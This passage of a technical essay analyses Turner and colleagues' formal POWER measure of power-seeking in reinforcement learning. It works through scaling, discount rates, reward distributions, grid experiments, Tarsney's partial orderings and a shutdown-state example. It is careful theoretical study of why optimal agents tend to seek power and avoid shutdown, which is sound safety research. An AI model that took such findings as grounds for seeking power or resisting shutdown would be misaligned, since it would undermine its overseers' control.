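The distinction matters in practice when an assistant must act before it learns its goal. Turner and colleagues prove that its expected performance then splits into two terms. The first is the mean reward of the states it passes through, up to and including the one where it learns the goal. The second is the discounted POWER of that last state. If the mean reward is equal everywhere, all policies do equally well on the first term and only POWER matters. Otherwise, the assistant may have to accept less POWER in exchange for higher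 mean reward before it learns the goal.

### The scale of a goal is a hidden weight

The factor (1−γ)/γ makes POWER comparable across discount rates. It is the same for every goal, so it does not put different goals on a common scale, which is a problem because POWER averages optimal value over goals.

The candy example shows how much can depend on it. We had three equally likely goals, each with a reward of 1 in one terminal state and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, they contribute as follows:

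| Goal | From *start* | From *wait* | From *candy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in *candy* | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Be in *chocolate* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Be in *hug* | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (POWER) | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

If the first goal gives a reward of 10 instead of 1, an agent with that goal behaves exactly as before, but the first row becomes ten times as large. POWER is then 3.93 for *start*, 0.67 for *wait* and 3.33 for *candy*. *Candy*, which allows only one of the three goals, now has more POWER than *wait*, which allows two. The same is true for any reward above 2.

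We could have got the same ranking by leaving the rewards alone and making the first goal ten times as likely as each of the others. The scores would then be 0.98, 0.17 and 0.83, each a quarter of its previous value because probabilities have to add up to 1. In general, a goal with probability p contributes p times the reward per step that the agent could get for it, so multiplying its rewards by c has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying p by c. Adding a constant to a goal's rewards doesn't change the ranking, since it raises every state's score equally.

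We can't determine the right scale for a reward function from an agent's behavior, because multiplying the function by ten doesn't change which policies are optimal. Economists face the same problem when they try to add up different people's utilities.

Uniform IID reward also weights goals unequally. Some of the reward functions it produces are nearly indifferent between *beach* and *cabin*, while others strongly prefer one of them. *Fork*'s lead over *end* comes from the gap between the two rewards, and the half of reward functions with the larger gaps accounts for about 79 percent of that lead. Giving strong preferences more weight may be reasonable if their strength means something, but here it is only a by-product of how we drew the numbers.

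### Ways to rescale goals

The mildest remedy is to keep all rewards within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. A goal with a probability of one in a thousand can then change the POWER of a state by at most 0.001, so no unlikely goal can outweigh the others. The range also doesn't depend on where the agent can go. However, it only limits how much influence a goal can have, so a goal that assigns a reward of 0.50 to one town and 0.51 to another still has very little influence on how we rate an agent that can choose between them.

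We could rescale every reward function so that its worst state has a reward of 0 and its best a reward of 1. That would equalize the ranges, but the scale would depend on which states we include in the model. Suppose someone's reward function has a value of 0 for one town and 1 for another, and we add a palace on Mars with a value of 100. After rescaling, the second town has a reward of only 0.01, so the choice between the towns barely affects the measure, even though the person can't get to Mars.

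This suggests using the best and worst values that the agent can actually attain. Turner does this in his dissertation for a related purpose, which is to measure how much an agent loses by following a policy that is not optimal for its goal. The plain difference between the optimal value and the policy's value becomes ten times as large if we multiply the rewards by ten. Dividing the difference by the optimal value solves that problem, but the result now changes if we add a constant. For example, a policy that earns 9 when the optimum is 10 loses 10 percent, but if we add 90 to both values it loses only 1 percent. Turner's **proportional regret** divides by the distance between the best and worst attainable values instead:

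(best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value).

If the worst policy earns 0, the loss in the example is a tenth, and it is still a tenth after we add 90 to all three values.

To compare power across states, we need to rescale each goal by the same values in every state, such as the best and worst values attainable from one fixed starting point. If we instead used the best and worst values attainable from the state we are assessing, an optimal agent would always get the full score of 1, so every state that gave the agent something to gain or lose would be equally powerful.

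With *start* as the yardstick in the candy example, each goal contributes 1 there. *Wait* then averages about 0.74 and *candy* 0.33, and multiplying one goal's rewards by ten makes no difference. (The chocolate and hug goals each contribute about 1.11 at *wait*, more than the supposed maximum, because the agent is already one step closer to them than it was at *start*.)

Rescaling has a drawback, since changes elsewhere can now alter a state's score. Suppose a chocolate factory opens one step away from *start* but out of reach from *wait*, and the chocolate goal gives it a reward of 2 per step. The best value attainable from *start* for that goal more than doubles, so the goal's contribution at *wait* falls from 1.11 to 0.5, even though an agent at *wait* can do everything it could do before. Under the original formula, the POWER of *wait* would stay the same, because it depends only on what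 the agent can do from there. Rescaling also gives a goal whose attainable outcomes barely differ in value the same range as one whose outcomes differ enormously.

Another approach is to treat each goal as something that either happens or doesn't, and to use the probability that the agent would achieve the goal if it tried. Probabilities already share a scale from 0 to 1, and 0 means the goal is out of reach. In the candy example, the average probabilities are 1 for *start*, 2/3 for *wait* and 1/3 for *candy*. The chocolate factory wouldn't change the average for *wait* unless we added a new goal.

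Rewarding an agent for being in a single state, as in the candy table, is similar but not quite the same, because reward accumulates over time. An agent at *home* can reach *shop* with certainty, but it can be there only every other step, so a goal that rewards being in *shop* contributes just 1/(1+γ), or about 0.53 at γ = 0.9.

Probabilities suit goals such as winning an election or catching a flight. They fit less well when a goal comes in degrees, such as having as much money as possible, because someone has to decide how much is enough. Nearly everyone can reach a threshold of one dollar and almost no one can reach a hundred billion, so neither threshold is much help in comparing a surgeon's power with a clerk's. A useful threshold lies between what the two can earn, so we need to know what the environment offers before we can choose one.

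## How the discount rate changes the measure

POWER averages future rewards, and the discount rate sets how much weight each step gets. At γ = 0.5, the next step has half the total weight, while at γ = 0.99, the first 69 steps together have about half. A state can therefore have more POWER than its neighbor at one discount rate and less at another in the same environment.

### The two limits

As γ approaches 0, all the weight moves to the next step, and POWER approaches the average reward of the agent's best next move. With uniform IID reward and deterministic moves, this is k/(k+1), where k is the number of states the agent can reach in one step. From *start* in the candy example, the agent can go to *candy* or *wait*, so POWER approaches 2/3. The chocolate and hugs beyond *wait* don't affect this limit. If a move has a random result, its value is the expected reward of the next state, so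 a coin toss between two states gives 1/2, while a choice between them gives 2/3.

As γ approaches 1, the weight on each step approaches zero, and only the long-run average reward per step matters. In an environment without chance, POWER then depends on which resting places and loops the agent can reach, however long it takes to get there. From *start* it can reach three resting places, so the limit is 3/4. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a more general term that also covers environments with chance, "recurrent state distribution", for the long-run frequencies with which a policy visits each state.

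Under uniform IID reward, loops are worth less than resting places. In this limit, the measure is 2/3 for a choice between two resting places and 37/60, or about 0.617, for a choice between two separate two-state loops. This is because a loop yields the average of its two rewards, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single reward.

Between the two limits, one state can overtake another in POWER as γ changes. Turner states in his dissertation that the ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. His proof relies on the continuity of POWER, which isn't quite enough, since two continuous curves can cross infinitely often as they approach their limits. The conclusion does hold for uniform IID reward, because each state's POWER then consists of finitely many pieces, each a ratio of polynomials in γ, and two such curves can cross only finitely many times.

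### Waiting for a better choice

In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues compare a state that offers a small choice immediately with one that offers a larger choice later. The first is our *fork*, where the agent chooses between two terminal states and has a POWER of 2/3 at every discount rate. From the second, which we call *queue*, the agent can only go to *desk*, where it chooses among three terminal states.

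At the next step, an agent in *queue* will be at *desk*, whose reward averages 1/2. That step has a weight of 1−γ. From then on, the agent collects the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, and those later steps have a total weight of γ. The POWER of *queue* is therefore

(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This equals 2/3 when γ = 2/3. Below that discount rate *fork* has more POWER, and above it *queue* does:

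| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *fork* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| *queue* | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

If an agent can go to either one, whether going to *queue* counts as seeking POWER depends on γ. Two observers using different discount rates could therefore disagree about whether the same move was POWER-seeking.

The calculation for *queue* is a case of a more general result about delay. Suppose the agent has no choice for ℓ steps and then arrives at a state s. Under IID reward, the POWER of the state where the wait begins is

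(1−γ^ℓ) · mean reward + γ^ℓ · POWER(s, γ).

The forced steps have a total weight of 1−γ^ℓ, and the agent can expect only the mean reward on each of them. Everything after its arrival at s has the remaining weight, γ^ℓ. As the wait gets longer, POWER moves from the POWER of s toward the mean. (If rewards are not IID, each state along the way contributes its own mean reward.)

For an impatient agent, even a short wait outweighs a large number of options. At γ = 0.9, a choice among three resting places gives more POWER than the immediate choice at *fork* if the wait is three steps, but not if it is four. With a ten-step wait, the agent needs 45 resting places to exceed the POWER at *fork*. With an eleven-step wait, no number of resting places is enough, because the best reward can't exceed 1 and so POWER can't exceed 1/2 + γ¹¹/2, or about 0.657, which is less than the POWER at *fork*. At γ =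 0.99, a choice among three resting places still gives more POWER than *fork* after a wait of 40 steps.

### Several choices in a row

The delay formula covers periods without any choice. The 2020 paper also has a formula for agents that make one choice after another, provided that no choice affects the ones that follow. More exactly, all the states the agent could be in after a given number of steps must lead to the same next states, or else all of them must be terminal. The agent can then simply take the best reward on offer at each step, and

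POWER = (1−γ) · (m₁ + γm₂ + γ²m₃ + …),

where m_t is the expected maximum of as many draws as there are states the agent could be in after t steps.

Take a traveler who picks one of two trains. Both trains go to the same three hotels, and every hotel leads to the same airport, where the traveler stays forever. Under uniform IID reward, the expected maxima are 2/3 for the trains, 3/4 for the hotels and 1/2 at every step from the airport on. POWER is

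(1−γ)(2/3 + 3γ/4) + γ²/2.

As γ increases from 0 to 1, the measure rises from 2/3 to about 0.674 at γ = 1/6, then falls to 1/2. It rises at first because a slightly patient traveler gains from taking the hotels into account, and falls later because a very patient traveler gives most weight to the airport, where there is nothing to choose.

If earlier choices restrict later ones, the sum is only an upper bound. For *home*, the bound is 2/3, which is more than its actual POWER.

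### Grids and mazes

To see what the discount rate does in larger environments, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for an agent moving around grids. The agent could step up, down, left or right wherever there was no wall, or stay where it was. Harris sampled reward functions from a uniform IID distribution and solved each one by value iteration.

On a three-by-three grid, the center had the most POWER and the corners had less. In a maze, POWER for a very short-sighted agent was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at all junctions throughout the maze. These results match the limit near γ = 0. An agent at a three-way junction has four possible next states, counting the one it is in, which gives a POWER of 4/5. A corridor has three, which gives 3/4, and a dead end has two, which gives 2/3.

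POWER was distributed differently across the maze for a farsighted agent. Harris compared two junctions with equally many exits, one at least ten steps from the bottom right corner of the maze and the other within seven steps of every cell. The short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at both, but the farsighted agent had more at the second. As Harris raised γ from 0.01 to 0.99, high POWER shifted from many local junctions to a few cells near the middle of the maze. He found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

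A very patient agent will go to the cell with the highest reward and stay there, whatever it passes through first. Its starting point matters only because of the reward it misses on the way. The best cell is equally likely to be anywhere, so the agent does best to start where the average trip is shortest, which explains the move to the center. On the small grid, the average distance to a randomly chosen cell is 1.33 steps from the center and 2 steps from a corner.

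The colors on the maps are easy to misread, however, because Harris rescaled them to the highest and lowest POWER in each frame of his animation. As γ approaches 0, POWER approaches 3/4 in a corner of the small grid and 5/6 in the center. As γ approaches 1, it approaches 9/10 in all nine cells, since the agent can reach any cell from any other and stay there. At γ = 0.99, the center and a corner differ by at most 0.02, because they are two steps apart. POWER becomes concentrated only in the sense that fewer cells are close to the top of a shrinking range. An agent in the corner still loses a step or two of good reward, but that is a tiny part of the reward it collects over a long future.

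Harris sees this concentration as a hint that farsighted agents might compete for the few best cells, but adds that experiments with a single agent can't establish this (he later studied pairs). The shrinking range weakens the hint, because an agent that can walk freely between all the cells has less to gain from holding the center as it becomes more patient. Competition seems more likely where an agent can lose a position for good.

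### Does patience always raise POWER?

A state's absolute POWER can fall as γ rises. The POWER of *home*, from the earlier comparison of three states, falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1, because a more patient agent gives more weight to the steps when it has to be back at *home*. Harris says in a footnote that absolute POWER always increases with γ because optimal value does. With rewards between 0 and 1, optimal value never falls as γ rises, but POWER multiplies the future part of that value by (1−γ)/γ, which gets smaller.

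The traveler on the way to the airport is another exception, as is any agent that chooses once between two states that both lead to the same terminal state. Such an agent's POWER is (1−γ) · 2/3 + γ/2, which falls steadily as γ rises.

Harris's remark is nevertheless true of his own grids, because his agent can stay in any cell. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.5 has found the best plan for some goal. An agent with γ = 0.9 can copy it more slowly. After its first move, it follows the same route but moves on with probability 1/9 at each step. The weight of the first stop is then 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.064 + ... = 0.5, the same as for the impatient agent. Every later stop also keeps its old weight. The patient agent can therefore match the impatient one for every goal, and may do better. The same argument works for any two discount rates, so POWER never falls as γ rises in an environment where the agent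 can always stay put. The argument fails at *home* because the agent can't stay at *shop*.

### Patience and foresight

The routes open to an agent are the same at every discount rate, and the definition assumes that the agent knows all of them. An agent with γ = 0.01 knows about the treasure at the end of the maze but gives almost no weight to a reward that takes so long to reach. Harris writes that a farsighted agent can "consider strictly more options", but an agent with a low γ can consider the same ones.

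Lowering γ is a poor way to represent an agent with limited foresight, which may care a great deal about the distant future but be able to plan only a few steps ahead. An agent with γ = 0.99 that starts in *queue* and sees only one step ahead must move to *desk*, where it sees all three terminal states and picks the best one. Its limited foresight doesn't reduce its reward, and it can expect an average of about 0.75 per step, whereas POWER at γ near 0 would be only 1/2.

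The two kinds of agent also have different reasons to gain power. If an agent can't work out a whole route to its goal, moving to a place with many exits is a sensible rule of thumb. An agent that discounts heavily but plans perfectly doesn't need this rule because it already knows the best route to its goal.

### Whose discount rate is it?

On one view, γ belongs to the agent, as part of what it wants. Turner and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they criticize empowerment, an older measure defined as the most information an agent's actions could carry about what it will observe n steps later. They object that the choice of n is arbitrary and that the measure leaves out the agent's own discount rate.

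That objection works if we know the agent's discount rate. But POWER is supposed to describe what a position offers before we know what the agent wants, and patience is surely part of what an agent wants. It is therefore odd to average over every possible preference about outcomes while fixing how much the agent prefers to reach them soon. If two people stand in the same queue, the definition assigns more POWER to the more patient one, even though the same things will happen to both if they make the same choices.

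The other answer is that whoever is measuring power chooses γ, according to how far ahead they want to look. This fits the purpose of the definition better, but it leaves γ about as arbitrary as n. We could also draw γ at random, as we do the reward function. If it were uniform between 0 and 1, *queue* would average 0.625 and *fork* 0.667, but we would still have to justify that distribution. POWER keeps one advantage over a fixed n, which is that it approaches a limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and his co-authors give an example where empowerment never converges as n grows, because it depends on whether n is even or odd.

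The right choice of γ depends on how long a step lasts. A discount rate of 0.99 per day is equivalent to about 0.9996 per hour. If we divide each day of a model into hours but leave γ at 0.99, we accidentally cut the horizon from months to days.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses two discount rates in an objective meant to make an AI system, called the robot, preserve and increase the power of the people around it. The first rate, γ_h, applies to a person's progress toward a goal, so a goal the person is certain to reach in exactly ten steps scores γ_h¹⁰. A smaller γ_h therefore favors goals that people can reach soon. The second rate, γ_r, determines how the robot weighs people's power now against their power later, and a smaller γ_r favors giving people power soon. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics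 of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), also separates the two rates. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham call both rates normative parameters, meaning that designers have to choose them based on what they value.

One of Heitzig and Potham's examples shows how much can depend on the choice of γ_h. A person orders a robot to do A or B but picks the wrong one a tenth of the time. The robot decides in advance how many times in a row the person must give the same answer before it obeys, and if the answers differ, they start again. With γ_r = 0, the robot is designed to consider only the person's power at that moment. Heitzig and Potham find that with γ_h = 0.99, the robot will most likely ask for the answer twice. Their formula gives once for γ_h = 0.9 and three times for γ_h = 0.999. The person's error rate is the same in each case, and the robot asks more times because the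 designer assumes a more patient person.

### Babies and adults

A commenter on Harris's post pointed out that if we measure power by options, we seem only to lose it as we get older, because our lives are finite and every decision rules something out. Babies would then have more power than adults. Harris thought the reasoning was right and suggested an experiment in which the agent enters a permanent "death" state after N turns.

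Turner proves that, as the commenter feared, no action can be expected to increase POWER in the limit γ = 1. Delay doesn't reduce the value of rewards at γ = 1, so an agent already has every option it would have after a move, because it can make that move first. For the same reason, staying put, where possible, counts as seeking as much POWER as any other action.

Below that limit, POWER can rise as a choice gets closer. At γ = 0.9, it rises from 0.725 to 0.75 when the agent moves from *queue* to *desk*. Under uniform IID reward, a single deterministic move can't raise POWER by more than (1−γ)/2, which is 0.05 here. Small increases could still add up to a large one over many moves, as in a long childhood.

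We can work out a simple version of Harris's experiment by hand. Let each step be a year, and let everyone die after 80 of them. Until the age of 18 a person has no choices at all, and from then on they can choose freely among three places every year. Rewards are uniform and IID, including the reward of being dead. The years with a choice average 3/4 and everything else averages 1/2, so the POWER of a newborn is

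1/2 + (γ¹⁸ − γ⁸⁰)/4,

and that of a 30-year-old, who has 50 years of choices left, is

1/2 + (1 − γ⁵⁰)/4.

| Discount rate per year | Newborn | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.537 | 0.749 |
| 0.98 | 0.624 | 0.659 |
| 0.995 | 0.561 | 0.555 |

The newborn has more POWER than the adult only if γ is above about 0.991. At that rate, roughly the first 76 years carry half the total weight, so this result requires looking about a lifetime ahead. Over that period it is not absurd to say that a newborn has more open to them, although most of us would call that potential rather than power. The comparison also overstates what the newborn can do, because POWER assumes optimal play from the first day.

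As γ approaches 1, both columns of the table approach 1/2, which is the POWER of an agent that is already dead. This happens because a sufficiently patient agent cares almost entirely about the endless time after its life. To measure the power of a mortal agent, we need either a discount rate that gives most of the weight to the agent's lifetime or a rule that stops counting reward at death.

We could also change the form of discounting. With a constant γ, an agent looks equally far ahead at every age. Marcus Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, recommends giving the k-th step of an agent's life a weight of 1/k² instead. At step k, roughly half of the remaining weight then falls within the next k steps, so a five-year-old looks about five years ahead and a forty-year-old about forty. This way, we don't have to pick a time scale. The drawback for people is that the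 horizon gets longer as their remaining time gets shorter.

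## How the choice of reward distribution changes the measure

Under uniform IID reward, a terminal state has the lowest possible POWER, 1/2. Another reward distribution can give the same state the highest POWER in the environment. The 2021 version of Turner's paper describes the extreme case, in which all the probability is on one reward function that is 1 in the shutdown state and 0 in every other state. An agent in the shutdown state then collects the full reward at every step, so that state's POWER is 1, the maximum.

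States near shutdown also have high scores. One step away, the score is 1, because POWER leaves out the present reward and the agent can shut itself down at the next step. From k steps away, the score is γ^(k−1). An agent that can't reach the shutdown state scores 0, even if it can reach every other state.

If shutdown is the only thing an agent could want, the formula correctly gives the shutdown state high POWER. But a distribution with only one goal has little to do with the ability to achieve *many* goals, so POWER matches the informal idea of power only if we choose the distribution with some care.

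### What the main choices assume

Under uniform IID reward, every state has the same reward distribution, so POWER depends only on the map of connections between states. Turner and his co-authors prove that two states have equal POWER if we can relabel the map so that one takes the other's place and every connection stays the same. In a house where each of four rooms opens onto the other three, all the rooms have the same POWER, whatever they are used for.

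This holds for every IID distribution, but the distributions differ in how often high and low rewards occur. One observer might expect an agent to care about a few states and be indifferent to the rest, while another might expect it to be satisfied in almost any state.

With one-state goals, one randomly chosen state has a reward of 1 and all the others have 0. This also treats the states alike, but their rewards are not independent, because if one state has the reward, no other state does. The candy table is based on a version with three possible goals. Such goals suit an agent trying to reach a particular state, but they don't allow for a second-best outcome.

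A prior over the goals people might actually hold does not treat all states alike. More people want to be in a kitchen than in a coal cellar, and someone who likes one beach will probably like the one next to it. Occasionally we can get such a prior from records, as an ambulance service can from the locations of its past calls. Usually there are no records, and two observers who disagree about what agents tend to want will assign different POWER to the same position.

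The early versions of the paper required IID reward. Turner and his co-authors explain that they could not prove much of interest without it, because a distribution could be tailored to make most goals favor any given part of the environment.

They also suspected that more plausible goals would not give different results. Their examples were cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine for a deadly virus, none of which a deactivated agent can do. These examples are a fair reason to expect shutdown to score low under realistic goals. They don't help us compare two working agents with different options, and those comparisons can depend heavily on the distribution.

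The relationship between states' rewards affects POWER even when each state's own reward distribution stays the same. Suppose the agent at *fork* chooses between *beach* and *cabin*, each with a reward distributed uniformly from 0 to 1. If the rewards are independent, the POWER of *fork* is 2/3. If they are always equal, the choice makes no difference and POWER falls to 1/2. If they always sum to 1, so that 0.8 at the beach means 0.2 at the cabin, POWER rises to 3/4.

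### Different answers within IID reward

Even if we require rewards to be IID, we still have to choose the distribution. With uniform rewards, *queue*, which leads through *desk* to three terminal states, has more POWER than *fork* when γ is above 2/3. Other IID distributions move that threshold.

Suppose that each state independently has a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. From *fork*, the agent collects 1 at every step unless both terminal states are worth 0, so its POWER is

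1 − (1−p)².

From *queue*, it expects p at *desk*, a step with a weight of 1−γ. After that it collects 1 unless all three terminal states are worth 0. Its POWER is

(1−γ)p + γ(1 − (1−p)³).

To find where the two are equal, start from p, which is what a single draw is worth on average. A second terminal state helps only if the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1, so it adds (1−p)p. A third helps only if the first two are worth 0 and it is worth 1, so it adds (1−p)²p. *Fork* has the gain from a second state in full. *Queue* has the gains from a second and a third, both multiplied by γ. The two positions are therefore equal when

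(1−p)p = γ · [(1−p)p + (1−p)²p],

and dividing both sides by (1−p)p gives γ = 1/(2−p).

At γ = 0.7, the results are:

| Reward of each state | POWER of *fork* | POWER of *queue* | *Queue* leads when γ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.220 | 0.526 |
| 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.763 | 0.667 |
| 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.969 | 0.909 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.667 |

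When p = 0.1, most places are worthless to the agent, and a third chance of finding a good one is nearly as useful as the second. When p = 0.9, two terminal states almost always include a good one. A third adds less than 0.01, which doesn't make up for a step at *desk* that one agent in ten will find worthless. So *queue* has more POWER when agents are hard to please, and *fork* has more when they are easy to please, although the map and the discount rate are the same. (The 2020 version of the paper assumes a continuous distribution, which excludes rewards of exactly 0 or 1, but two narrow peaks near those values give almost the same scores.)

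The threshold always lies between 1/2 and 1. A third independent draw never adds more to the expected maximum than the second, because it has to exceed two earlier draws instead of one. If the second adds a and the third adds b, the threshold is a/(a+b), with b between 0 and a. For γ below 1/2, *fork* therefore has at least as much POWER as *queue* under every IID distribution. Above 1/2, which state has more POWER depends on the distribution.

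Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of reward distribution. For example, *home*, which alternates between an average draw and the better of two draws, has more power than one of *end* and *fork* and less than the other under every IID distribution in which rewards vary.

Turner and his co-authors point out that uniform IID reward has the maximum entropy of all distributions with rewards between 0 and 1, which means roughly that it builds in the least information about the agent's goal. This argument for uniform reward depends on the scale on which we measure reward. If we square every reward, each goal still ranks the states in the same order, and an agent at *fork* or *desk* still picks the same terminal state. But the expected highest reward in one, two and three draws changes from 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 to 1/3, 1/2 and 3/5, and the threshold moves from 0.667 to 0.625. At γ = 0.65, *fork*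 has more POWER with the original rewards and *queue* has more with the squared ones. Someone who thought of goals in terms of squared rewards could make the same maximum-entropy argument and get a different ranking.

### Comparing permuted distributions

The 2021 version of the paper drops the IID assumption without choosing another distribution instead. Turner and his co-authors take any reward distribution and permute it in every possible way, reassigning the rewards among the states (*beach* and *cabin* might swap rewards, for example). They then compare the POWER of two states under each resulting distribution. If the first state wins at least as many of these comparisons as it loses, whatever the starting distribution, it has at least as much POWER for "most" distributions. They liken this to a vote.

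Take the shutdown example again, in a world that contains only the shutdown state *off*, *fork* and the two terminal states that *fork* leads to. We start with a reward of 1 in *off* and 0 elsewhere. Permuting this can put the reward in any of the four states:

| State with the reward | POWER of *off* | POWER of *fork* |
|---|---|---|
| *off* | 1 | 0 |
| *beach* | 0 | 1 |
| *cabin* | 0 | 1 |
| *fork* | 0 | 0 |

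*Fork* scores higher in two comparisons and lower in one. In the last row both score 0, because the agent leaves *fork* at once and can't return. Some tailored distributions still make shutdown the best state, but more of them favor *fork*.

*Fork* can't lose such a vote because each distribution that gives *off* more POWER can be paired with one that gives *fork* more, and no two share the same partner. The partner is found by swapping the rewards of *off* and *beach*. After the swap, an agent at *fork* can go to *beach* and collect what *off* used to offer. An agent at *off* is left with what *beach* used to offer, which *fork* could match before the swap. *Fork* therefore has more POWER under the new distribution. Turner and his co-authors prove a general version for every discount rate, which applies when one state's options include a copy of all the other's non-dominated options.

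*Queue* and *fork* don't meet this condition, because neither offers a copy of what the other offers. Permuting an IID reward distribution leaves it unchanged, so the vote comes down to a single comparison. We have just seen that at γ = 0.7, *queue* wins this comparison for p = 0.1 and loses it for p = 0.9, so the vote can't rank the two.

The vote can't rank them at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because *fork* wins under IID reward if p is close enough to 1, but *queue* wins if we start from a goal that rewards a single state. Of the eight states in their combined world, *fork* wins only when the reward is at *beach* or *cabin*. *Queue* wins when the reward is at *desk* or any of the three terminal states beyond it, which gives it four wins and two losses.

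Counting wins leaves out their size. At γ = 0.4, *fork* wins twice by 1, while *queue* wins once by 0.6 and three times by 0.4. If the eight goals are equally likely, the average is 0.25 for *fork* and 0.225 for *queue*, so *fork* has more POWER even though it wins for fewer goals.

Counting each permutation once also assumes that all permutations of a goal are equally likely. Suppose a model of a house has twenty states, the floor is clean in ten of them, and a goal gives each of those ten a reward of 1. There are 184,756 ways to spread ten such rewards over twenty states. Only one of them rewards exactly the ten clean-floor states, and most of the others reward a jumble of states that no one would ask for. If the goal comes from a person who wants a clean floor, it makes little sense to give every permutation the same weight.

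Turner and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that some permuted versions may be more likely than others. They add in their discussion that the designers of an AI system usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not favor harmful kinds of power-seeking. Counting the permuted versions that favor a position therefore reflects the symmetry of the environment. To estimate what an unknown agent is likely to gain from that position, we also need a probability for each permutation, and equal probabilities are themselves a prior.

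### Power as a partial ordering

Perhaps we should accept that some positions cannot be ranked. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) works out how much of a ranking follows from a few weak assumptions about an unknown agent's goals.

His agents move through a finite decision tree to a final outcome, and each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. There are no rewards along the way and no discounting. The relevant feature of a position is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about from there. An agent that can choose between a coin toss and a certain win can also produce any mixture of the two by randomizing.

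Tarsney makes three assumptions about the distribution of utility functions. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves it unchanged. It must give positive probability to every region of possible utility functions, so that it rules out no kind of goal in advance. And it must give zero probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. These assumptions allow uniform IID utilities, but also many distributions in which utilities depend on each other.

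He then defines four ways in which one position can have more power than another. The simplest is inclusion, in which the first position offers every lottery that the second does, and at least one more. Survival is an example if we assume that a living agent could do nothing and so produce whatever would have happened after its death. A stricter condition requires the first position to also offer every small variation on each of the second position's lotteries. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers a position that meets this condition. Extra money or energy comes close to meeting it if it improves the agent's chances at whatever the agent might attempt. The other two conditions are the same as these two, except that we may first relabel the outcomes of the weaker position, as in Turner's permutations.

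Average value agrees with all four under any permitted distribution. Relabeling doesn't change the average because the distribution is symmetric. Extra lotteries can't lower it, since new options never do, and Tarsney's second assumption ensures that some agents gain from them.

A random agent isn't always more likely to choose the position with the higher average value. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up leads to a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes A, B and C. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with chances of either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down gives more power in the relabeled sense. But agents that prefer A go up and agents that prefer B go down, so the two choices are equally likely. Going down still has the higher average value, because an agent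 that prefers B gains twice as much by going down as an agent with an equally strong preference for A would lose.

None of the four conditions ranks every pair of positions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict behavior under every permitted distribution. A ranking predicts behavior if a random agent is at least as likely to choose a position as any alternative ranked no higher, and strictly more likely when the alternative is ranked lower. His proof compares the power to rule out one outcome with the power to make one outcome more likely.

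Suppose an employer is about to send an employee to one of four cities. In the first position, the employee can veto one city, and each of the other three then has a 1/3 chance. In the second, the employee can name a favorite, which then has a 1/2 chance, while the other three have a 1/6 chance each.

An easy-to-please employee assigns a utility of 0 to one hated city and 1 to each of the other three. Vetoing the hated city guarantees a utility of 1, while naming a favorite leaves a 1/6 chance of the hated city and so gives an expected utility of 5/6. A hard-to-please employee assigns a utility of 1 to one city and 0 to each of the other three. This employee's expected utility is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 with naming a favorite. If the hated or wanted city is equally likely to be any of the four, both distributions are symmetric.

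| Employee | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please | 0.33 | 0.50 |

These two distributions exclude all other kinds of goals, and Tarsney's second assumption forbids excluding them. We can satisfy this assumption by giving all other utility functions a tiny total probability, which barely changes the results. Nearly all agents then choose the veto under one distribution and the favorite under the other, so neither position can rank above or equal to the other. The averages differ in the same way, so we can't rank the positions by average value either without saying more about the distribution.

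Uniform IID utilities give a complete ranking of the two positions, but not a very convincing one, because it depends on assuming that employees are neither especially easy nor especially hard to please. Under Tarsney's general rule, with n cities, the favorite city has a probability of 3/(n+2) and each of the others 1/(n+2). With these probabilities, the veto has the higher average when there are three cities, both positions average exactly 0.6 when there are four, and the favorite has the higher average when there are five or more.

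Tarsney also considers a measure that takes the highest probability the agent could give each event, meaning each set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all events. This measure ranks every pair of positions. It is average optimal value under the 0-or-1 distribution with p = 1/2, although it looks like a direct measure of influence that needs no distribution of goals. The two are equivalent because an event is the same thing as a utility function that is 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, and counting all events equally amounts to tossing a fair coin for each outcome's utility.

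The disagreement disappears for agents with enough power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty has every lottery available, so it could not do better elsewhere, whatever its utility function. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. He expects real choices in a world of many competing agents to involve trade-offs, in which each option closes off something that another leaves open. To rank such options, a measure has to assume something about goals.

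### Goals over states and goals over histories

All these distributions assign rewards or utilities to a list of states or outcomes that the modeler has to draw up. Under IID reward, each item on the list has its own independent reward, so splitting one state into two can create a choice where there was none.

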